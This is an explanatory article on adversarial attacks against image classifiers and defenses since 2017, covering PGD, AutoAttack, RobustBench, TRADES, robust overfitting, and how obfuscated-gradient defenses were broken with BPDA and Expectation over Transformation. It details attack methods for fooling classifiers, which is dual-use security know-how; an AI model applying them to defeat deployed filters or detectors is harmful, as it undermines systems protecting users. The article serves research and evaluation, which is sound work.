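# Adversarial training in image classifiers since 2017: the slow rise of robust accuracy and what it shows about research effort

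## What does it mean for an image classifier to be robust, and how is it measured?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers are very accurate on ordinary photographs, but a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make them return the wrong label. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to such changes.

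Security is one reason to study robustness, since somebody may profit when a spam filter or a malware detector fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives another reason that applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a failure. A deliberate search for the worst case can reveal it much sooner.

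### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. Most of this research uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, so an image is 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which pass these numbers through many layers of multiplication and addition, using adjustable numbers called weights, and produce one score per class. The class with the highest score is the answer. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

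Training uses a measure of how wrong the network's answer is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. To reduce the loss, the training program computes its gradient with respect to the weights, which is a list of how quickly the loss changes as each weight increases. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

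The same calculation yields the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which consists of 3,072 slopes, one for each brightness value in the image. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption that a tiny change to an image does not change how a good network classifies it. They picked an image and a wrong label, then used an optimizer to search for the smallest change that would produce that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled varied photographs correctly before the change and labelled them all "ostrich" afterwards. The average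 distortion was about 0.65 percent of the brightness range. The team named the altered images adversarial examples.

Random noise of the same size as an adversarial change has almost no effect on accuracy. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to pictures of handwritten digits so heavy that a person could hardly read them, and accuracy was still 51 percent. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on entirely separate images, so the failures were not specific to one network.

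A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original image, L is the loss and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the image. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign at each brightness value, raising the value by a small fixed amount ε where the gradient is positive and lowering it by ε where the gradient is negative. The proposed explanation is that networks behave in a largely linear way, so these small changes add up. If a simple linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, the step shifts its output by ε·m·n, which can be large even when ε is small because n runs into the thousands. On one CIFAR-10 network the method caused an error rate of 87.15 percent, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of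 96.6 percent.

Stronger attacks take many smaller steps. The best known is projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) also used in training.

### What the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust needs to state what the attacker wants, knows and can change, which security researchers call the threat model. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker who may change the whole image can always fool the classifier.

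In the standard setting, any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, who has the model's weights and code. This white-box assumption follows Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. Full access also improves measurement because it permits the strongest attacks, which *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives as the reason the assumption became so common. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

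Researchers use two distances to measure the size of the change to an image. The ℓ∞ distance ("L-infinity") between two images is the largest difference in any single brightness value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance allowed.

On the small images, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each of an image's 3,072 values by up to eight steps. A value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, because brightness can't go below zero. The attacker chooses each change separately, so even counting only whole steps, there are up to 17 to the power of 3,072 possible images, a number with 3,780 digits.

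The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, with brightness rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An attacker could use it to shift one value by half its range, or to shift every value by a little over two steps. The ℓ∞ budget allows a larger change overall. Shifting all 3,072 values by eight steps produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

Researchers chose these limits so that the allowed changes would never alter an image's true label, an assumption that later work has questioned. Real attackers need not stay within these limits. Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is "highly limited" but defend it by arguing that a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

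### The three datasets

Nearly all the results concern three public collections of labelled images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format but 100 classes, with 500 training images per class compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10.

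ImageNet is much larger. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a version with 1,000 classes (120 of them dog breeds), 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images. The usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet is 4/255, half that for the CIFAR sets.

Without an attacker, the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.50 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 96.08 percent on CIFAR-100 and 91.0 percent on ImageNet, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

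### Two accuracies, one of them only a bound

Those figures are clean accuracies, meaning the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every alteration within the attacker's budget. The two can differ greatly. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this work, includes for comparison an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78 percent and a robust accuracy of 0.0 percent.

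Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, which only requires running the classifier on the test images and counting the correct answers. Nobody can try every permitted version of even one image. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Researchers instead attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly.

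The resulting number is an upper bound. When an attack finds an adversarial example, the matter is closed for that image. When an attack fails, the image may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak. A better attack can therefore lower a model's measured robust accuracy, but it can never raise it, because the adversarial examples already found do not go away. (Certified methods approach the true figure from below, with proofs.)

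A demonstration in RobustBench's software shows the effect on a small scale. Croce and colleagues take 50 CIFAR-10 test images, 46 of which a robust model labels correctly. Under a plain PGD attack, the model still labels 29 of the 50 correctly, or 58 percent. An improved version of PGD reduces this to 27, and a second improved version, run on those 27 images, causes one more error, which lowers the same model's score to 52 percent.

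Measured robustness therefore depends on the choice of attack. Some papers define robust accuracy as accuracy under a PGD attack with fixed steps, a usage that *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces to Mądry and colleagues. The score then depends on the attack's settings. The researchers proposing the defense may have picked these settings themselves, and they have little incentive to look for the most damaging ones.

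### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune. Two of the four correct specific faults in PGD.

**APGD with cross-entropy** adjusts its step size as it runs. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its result depends heavily on which size the user picks. APGD starts with large steps and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point it has found.

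**APGD with the DLR loss** avoids a fault in the cross-entropy loss. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct label, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant causes this without changing its answers. The DLR loss (difference of logits ratio) divides the gap between the correct label's score and a wrong label's score by another gap among the top scores, so the constant cancels out. AutoAttack runs it against nine wrong labels in turn. One CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67 percent accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy but only 41.16 percent with the DLR loss.

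**FAB** uses gradients, as APGD does, but searches for the smallest change that alters the label rather than the most damaging change within the budget.

**Square Attack** uses no gradients. It makes random changes to an image, checks the model's output scores, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It can therefore succeed where misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail.

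AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any one of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the gap was more than 10 points. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure. The robust accuracy of the classifier by Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04 to 44.04 percent. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim that no stronger attack exists. It has kept that role, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool.

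### RobustBench

A fixed attack works well only on certain kinds of models, so RobustBench restricts which models may enter. A model must in general have nonzero gradients with respect to its input. Some defenses round the input to a few coarse levels, which makes these gradients zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. The model must also contain no randomness, because a random model can label the same image differently on two runs, which makes robust accuracy harder to define and adds noise to every gradient. Finally, the model must not run an optimization loop while classifying, because computing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

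Croce and colleagues justify the rules by noting that, in past defenses, these features often made gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. Judging such a defense fairly requires an adaptive attack designed by hand for that defense. The organizers acknowledge that the rules would also keep a sound defense with these features off the leaderboard. They have said they will relax the rules if a reliable standard test for such models appears.

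For each model the leaderboard gives two robust accuracies. The "AutoAttack" column holds the result of the fixed test. The "best known" column holds the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation, including adaptive attacks by outsiders. For most entries the two are the same or nearly so. Three CIFAR-10 entries show how they can part:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | What lowered the figure |
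|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse (largest version) | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with a smooth stand-in for a step that blocks gradients |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adversarial examples made on the model it was built from |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts |

AutoAttack now shows a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the other three attacks. The warning was added because Square Attack, which uses only a model's output scores, had done much better against the k-Winners-Take-All model than attacks with full access to it. That should not happen unless the gradients are misleading.

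Which model ranks first can depend on which robust accuracy figure is used. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack figure and names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, while RobustBench ranks by the best known figure and places it second. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is more accurate.

Robust classification on CIFAR-10 is a useful test of effort-sensitivity, meaning how much the outcome on a problem would change with more or better directed work. The goal has stayed fixed through years of research, and the score is public.

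## How does adversarial training work, and what did it achieve at first?

Adversarial training runs an attack during training, so that the network learns from pictures just altered to raise its loss. The attack starts afresh each time a picture is reused, because the network's weights have changed. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way in 2014, using their one-step attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues introduced the version that became the standard defense.

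### The objective

Their starting point is a single formula:

min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, x is a training image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the image, with one number for each brightness value. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, which on CIFAR-10 contains every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255. L is the loss, and θ stands for the network's weights. The inner part, "max over δ in S", is the highest loss that any permitted change can cause on one image. E averages this worst case over all the images, and training adjusts the weights to make that average as low as possible.

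Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. They are useful here because a low worst-case loss provides a guarantee. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.69, the correct label keeps more than half of the probability under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks nobody has invented yet. In practice, though, training and testing can only use the worst change that an attack finds.

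### One training step

The attack that Mądry and colleagues chose was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this update:

new image = Π( current image + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The step size is α, and Π stands for pulling the image back inside the budget. A common recipe for CIFAR-10 uses ten steps of size 2 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. (The 2017 paper used seven.)

If a brightness value is 100 in the original picture, the attack first moves it to a random point between 92 and 108, such as 97. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. As long as the slope at this value is positive, the value rises to 99, 101, 103, 105 and then 107. The next step would take it to 109, which is outside the budget, so Π puts it back to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each in its own direction. Ten steps of size 2 add up to 20, so a value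 can reach either end of its permitted range, which is 16 wide, from any starting point.

After the attack has altered a batch of images, often 128, the training program uses the altered images and their original labels to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. It adjusts the weights once, then moves on to the next batch.

This adjustment might not lower the worst-case loss, because changing the weights also changes which δ is worst. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization. Under the theorem, a small step against the gradient at the worst image reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a neural network, because its units are not smooth everywhere and finding the true maximum is infeasible. Still, the loss on attacked training images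 fell steadily in their experiments.

They also checked how far PGD might be from the true maximum. They attacked a handful of images, starting from 100,000 random points for each. The runs produced many different altered images, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any gradient-based attack.

Training on one-step examples is not enough at this budget. A network trained this way labelled 95.1 percent of one-step examples correctly but 0.0 percent of PGD examples, because it had fitted the narrow set of changes that the one-step attack produces.

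Every PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, which takes as much computation as an ordinary training step. Running a ten-step attack before each weight update therefore takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) likewise puts the slowdown at typically more than tenfold. Several groups have since found faster methods. On RobustBench, four methods built for speed have robust accuracies between 41 and 45 percent, close to the 2017 model's 44.04 percent.

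### A linear example

A classifier with no hidden layers shows what the objective rewards. Suppose it multiplies each of an image's 3,072 brightness values (rescaled to between 0 and 1) by a weight, adds the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive. For a picture of a cat, the total is the margin, or how far the score is from the wrong answer.

The one-step sign attack is the best possible here. It moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the average absolute weight is 0.0065, that sum is about 20. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attack lowers the score by about 0.63. A picture that scored 0.5 drops to −0.13, and the classifier no longer labels it "cat".

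Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. With 3,072 random signs, the typical shift is only about 0.011, so noise does little harm.

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum needs no search, and adversarial training is ordinary training with every margin reduced by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training can make this reduction less damaging by shrinking all the weights or by using fewer inputs. Halving the weights in the example halves the margin to 0.25 and the attacker's shift to 0.31, so the picture is still misclassified, but by a smaller amount and at a lower loss. To see why using fewer inputs helps, suppose one brightness value leans toward the correct answer by 0.02 on average. A weight w on it adds 0.02 × w to the average margin but lets the attacker remove 0.031 × w, so the classifier does better ignoring it. Only inputs that carry more signal than the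 attacker can remove are worth using. A classifier that reached the same margin of 0.5 with absolute weights summing to 10 would lose only 0.31 to the attack and still classify the picture correctly.

For linear models, adversarial training closely resembles the lasso, a method statisticians have long used to get models that use few inputs by penalizing the sum of absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the lasso adds its penalty to the loss, where it always applies, whereas adversarial training subtracts it from the margin, where it stops mattering once the margins are large. For linear regression, *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) shows that the loss under attack is exactly the ordinary squared error plus two terms that both grow with the sum of the absolute weights. Beyond linear models, *Duality for the Adversarial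 Total Variation* (2026) builds on a result that, for any two-class problem, relates adversarial training to ordinary training plus a penalty.

Mądry and colleagues found something similar in a real network, which they had trained on handwritten digits. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter sets every brightness value below some threshold to zero, which removes any small change to a dark pixel. They then built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

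### The results of 2017

The digits came from MNIST, a collection of small grey images that was then the usual first test for a new method. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the full brightness range, far more than on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 99.2 percent on clean images to 6.4 percent under the one-step attack. The adversarially trained network scored 98.8 percent on clean images and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack in the paper, 100 steps of PGD with 20 random starts per image.

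CIFAR-10 was much harder. The best adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for the same design with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under the one-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 percent under twenty steps. The ordinary network's accuracy under twenty steps was 3.5 percent. When the attacker had no access to the weights and had to prepare the images on a separately trained copy, the robust network's accuracy was 64.2 percent.

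Mądry and colleagues attributed much of the remaining gap to network size. On MNIST, their smallest networks returned the same digit for every picture after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, though, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy under twenty-step PGD only from 43.7 to 45.8 percent, while clean accuracy rose from 79.4 to 87.3 percent. They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but expected larger networks and more work in the same direction to fix it. The two datasets may differ partly because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white removes most of what an attacker can do. This doesn't work for colour photographs.

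### The public challenges

The team then invited other researchers to break its models. For the first contest, it gave entrants the training code and the network's design but kept the weights secret (*mnist challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Entrants submitted altered copies of the 10,000 test images. The best entry, which used a second neural network to generate the changes, reduced the model's accuracy to 92.76 percent. The team published the weights in October 2017 and opened a second leaderboard in November for attacks with full access. Its own first entry, 100-step PGD with 50 random starts, reduced accuracy to 89.62 percent. The best later entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00 percent, a further drop of less than two points in nearly four years.

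The contest for the other dataset, *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), followed the same pattern. While the weights were secret, nobody beat the organizers' own entry, which left 63.39 percent. After their release in December 2017 the measured robust accuracy fell by a few points:

| Attack on the released CIFAR-10 model | Year | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attack | 2017 | 55.55% |
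| PGD, 20 steps | 2017 | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 random starts | 2018 | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 2018 | 44.71% |
| AutoAttack | 2020 | 44.04% |

RobustBench still lists the last of these figures. The first serious measurement was three percentage points too high, at a time when the accuracy of many rival defenses was falling to nearly zero when they were attacked properly. The conjecture about PGD has therefore held up fairly well for the networks it was based on.

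### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues started by dividing robust error into two parts. Clean error comes from images the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. Boundary error comes from images it gets right, but which lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a permitted change can push them over. The 2017 model had 87.3 percent clean accuracy and 47.0 percent accuracy under PGD, so its clean error was 12.7 percent and its boundary error was about 40 percent.

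Ordinary adversarial training handles both parts with one loss. The method of Zhang and colleagues, called TRADES, gives each part its own term:

loss = L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output on the original image x, and x′ is any image within the budget. The first term rewards a correct answer on x. The second measures how far an attacker can move the output from f(x), whether or not f(x) is correct. It doesn't use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. The number β (1/λ in the paper) sets the weight of stability relative to clean accuracy. The training step is nearly the same as before, except that PGD now maximizes the second term. PGD has to start a tiny random distance from x, because at x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

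Varying β shows the exchange directly. These are results for one mid-sized CIFAR-10 network under 20-step PGD:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 1 to 3 lowers clean accuracy by about three points and raises robust accuracy by five. Going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another two points and raises robust accuracy by only one. Zhang and colleagues thought the trade-off was partly inherent in the problem, but this is still disputed.

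With β set to 6 and the larger design that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.61 percent under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04 percent for the 2017 model. Its clean accuracy was 84.92 percent. TRADES also won a public competition with about 2,000 submissions at the 2018 NeurIPS conference. AutoAttack later lowered its robust accuracy to 53.08 percent, still nine points above the 2017 model under the same attack. A better loss function seemed to have produced a large advance.

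### Robust overfitting

A year later, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that much of this advance had a simpler source. They repeated the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. The standard schedule reduces the size of the weight updates at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). Shortly afterwards, robust test accuracy under ten-step PGD jumped to 56.8 percent. It then fell to 48.6 percent by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. The network was learning to resist attacks on its training images at the expense of images it had not seen.

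Rice and colleagues found that during adversarial training, robust test accuracy fell as training continued on every dataset they tried. They named the effect robust overfitting. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy fell from 28.1 to 21.4 percent. On ImageNet, further training of a published model lowered it from 37.3 to 14.5 percent. By contrast, practitioners usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, and test accuracy rarely falls.

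The remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked robust accuracy on them, and kept the weights from when it was highest. For a smaller network, those weights had a robust accuracy of 53.1 percent on the test images, within 0.2 points of the highest reached at any time in training.

They then compared the plain 2017 method with TRADES, using the same network design and attack. With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached 57.7 percent robust accuracy, slightly above the best figure reported in the TRADES paper. The TRADES result had also depended on stopping at a good moment, and when they let training run to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4 percent. They concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the gains from training algorithms introduced since 2017. RobustBench results support this conclusion, with 53.42 percent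 for their model and 53.08 for TRADES, although their network is wider, which gives it some advantage.

So stopping training at the right time could achieve most of the gains from around two years of new algorithms. Rice and colleagues also tried the usual methods for reducing overfitting. They penalised the weights, masked parts of the pictures, and blended pairs of pictures, but none of these worked better than early stopping. The one clear improvement came from adding 500,000 extra pictures labelled by an ordinary classifier, which together with early stopping brought robust accuracy to 59.8 percent.

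### Later work on the objective

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) later argued, in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, that the min-max objective itself gives the attacker the wrong goal. The attacker should be trying to cause classification errors, but both sides work with the cross-entropy loss, which is only an upper bound on the error. The defender can soundly reduce errors by lowering that bound, but raising it does not guarantee that the attacker causes any.

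An attacker who maximizes the loss can pick an image that the classifier still labels correctly and miss one that fools it. With ten classes, for example, one altered image might give the correct label a probability of 0.11 and every other label 0.10 or less. The classifier is still right, even though the loss is high, at about 2.2. Another altered image might give the correct label 0.49 and a wrong one 0.51. This is an adversarial example, but its loss is only about 0.7, so the attacker would choose the first image.

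An alternative form of adversarial training gives the attacker and the defender different goals. For each wrong label, the attacker looks for a change to the image that raises that label's score above the correct label's. It then keeps the change that gives a wrong label the largest margin over the correct one, even if that margin is negative. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy on the changed image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so this method requires nine attacks per image instead of one.

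The new method nearly eliminated robust overfitting. Under 40-step PGD, a network trained this way with ten-step attacks scored 45.2 percent at its best and 45.0 at the end of training, while one trained with plain PGD fell from 45.9 to 39.5. Peak accuracy did not improve, however, and under a stronger attack the best versions of the two networks scored 44.3 and 44.4 percent. Doubling the training attack to 20 steps raised the new method's score by about one point, to 45.3, but took much more computing. The method therefore offers little to anyone who already stops training early. Robey (2024) makes the same case for the two-goal version in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a dissertation that began to circulate more widely in 2025.

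Robey and colleagues concluded that robust overfitting is a by-product of the mistaken objective, but later work makes that less certain. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) examines another formulation, in which the attacker shifts the whole distribution of images by a limited amount instead of altering each image separately. This version overfits too. The paper argues that this happens because the training set is only a sample and the objective ignores the resulting statistical error, so it adds an allowance for that error to the objective. This explanation fits well with the benefit that Rice and colleagues got from extra images.

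Overfitting also depends on the size of the perturbation budget. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found severe overfitting at the larger budgets in common use, such as 8/255, and much less at 2/255, and looked for the cause in features that several classes share. *Does Order Matter* (2026) briefly surveys other possible causes, including the number of labelled images that robust learning needs and the complexity of the function the network has to represent.

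The theory of adversarial training has advanced further than its practice. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a result that turns the min-max problem into a single maximization for the attacker, whose solution also gives the optimal attacks. Researchers still train CIFAR-10 networks largely as they did in 2017, with PGD on each batch and a rule for when to stop.

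## Why did most other defenses fail once they were attacked properly?

Besides adversarial training, researchers tried cleaning images before classifying them, adding randomness, combining several networks, and building networks from unusual parts. Many of these defenses took less compute to train and had higher reported scores, but few of those scores held up under later testing. In *AutoAdvExBench*, a paper on automating attacks on defenses, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

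Most of these defenses made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. If a defense spoils the gradient that PGD follows, PGD fails to find the adversarial examples and the measured robust accuracy is high, but an attack that searches differently can still find them.

### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defense has obfuscated gradients if its design makes the gradients useless to an attacker. They found three kinds of obfuscated gradients and a way around each.

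Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because some step in the defense jumps instead of changing smoothly. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising it to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero. Just past 0.7, the seventh digit flips from 0 to 1, and PGD has no direction to follow in either case.

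The attacker can get around this with a smooth stand-in for the step that blocks the gradient. The image still goes through the real defense, which gives the real output. Only when working backwards from that output to the gradient does the attacker swap in a smooth function that behaves similarly, such as one in which each digit rises gradually once the brightness passes its threshold. This is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Some defenses clean up an image and return nearly the same image, and for these the attacker can simply pretend that the cleaning does nothing:

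gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the cleaned image g(x)

Here g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but following it over many steps still leads to an adversarial example. Using the stand-in for g on both the forward and backward passes worked far less well, or not at all.

Defenses that use randomness produce stochastic gradients. One such defense resized each image at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allows about 12,500 arrangements. A gradient computed for one arrangement may not help with the next. The designers called an attack on a larger set of arrangements "computationally impossible", but the attacker doesn't need to try them all. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker can average the gradients from a few random draws. This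 method is called Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Against a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough for the attack to succeed.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long computation, such as an optimization loop, before classifying. If every step halves the gradient, a hundred steps shrink it by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if every step doubles it, they enlarge it by the same factor.

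An attacker can get past some defenses with a change of variables. Suppose a defense replaces each input with the closest image that a generator network can produce. The attacker searches the generator's inputs, which are short lists of numbers, for one that produces an image close to the original that the classifier mislabels. Since the generator produced this image, the defense should leave it unchanged, so the attacker never has to compute a gradient through the defense's search for the closest image.

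### Nine defenses from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 ICLR machine learning conference. They chose the nine that were said to withstand an attacker with full access but had no mathematical proof. They attacked each one within the limits its designers had set. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

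| Defense | Kind of obfuscated gradient | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
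| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The designers had reported much higher accuracy in their own tests. The strongest input transformations had kept over 60 percent, PixelDefend 46 percent and thermometer encoding 50 percent. The partially broken defense was Defense-GAN, which uses a generator in the way described above. The change of variables defeats it completely in principle, but its search for the closest image is imperfect, and this disturbed the attacker's images too. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45 percent of the time.

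Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for this problem. A many-step attack should do better than a one-step attack, and an attacker with full access to the model should do better than one without. If the allowed change to the image is large enough, any attack should succeed every time. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed. If a test result breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably failing because of this problem rather than because the classifier is robust.

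The thermometer encoding paper already showed one of these signs. It combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 percent accuracy against an attacker with full access to the network, but only 67 percent against images prepared on a different network without access to the defended one. The BPDA attack later reduced accuracy to 30 percent, well below the 47 percent for adversarial training alone. The combined defense did worse because its designers had trained the network against a weak attack.

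This helps explain why ordinary adversarial training survived. It adds nothing to the classifier that blocks or randomizes the gradient, and its training depends on PGD finding damaging changes. PGD also worked on the finished network, fooling it on many images, about as often as Mądry and colleagues had said it would. They had run all the checks for obfuscated gradients before publishing.

Cascade adversarial training also held up under attack, but its claimed robustness was much lower. It kept about 15 percent accuracy at roughly half the usual perturbation budget, while the model by Mądry and colleagues kept over 70 percent at that same budget.

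### Thirteen defenses that had seemed well tested

After 2018, most designers tried to attack their own defenses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas. Ten had come with an adaptive evaluation, but they broke all thirteen using only well-known techniques.

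One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, obfuscated gradients on purpose. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest outputs (a tenth of them in the version tested) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, so the gradient at any single point doesn't show how the loss changes over a wider region. The designers reported 50.0 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained version.

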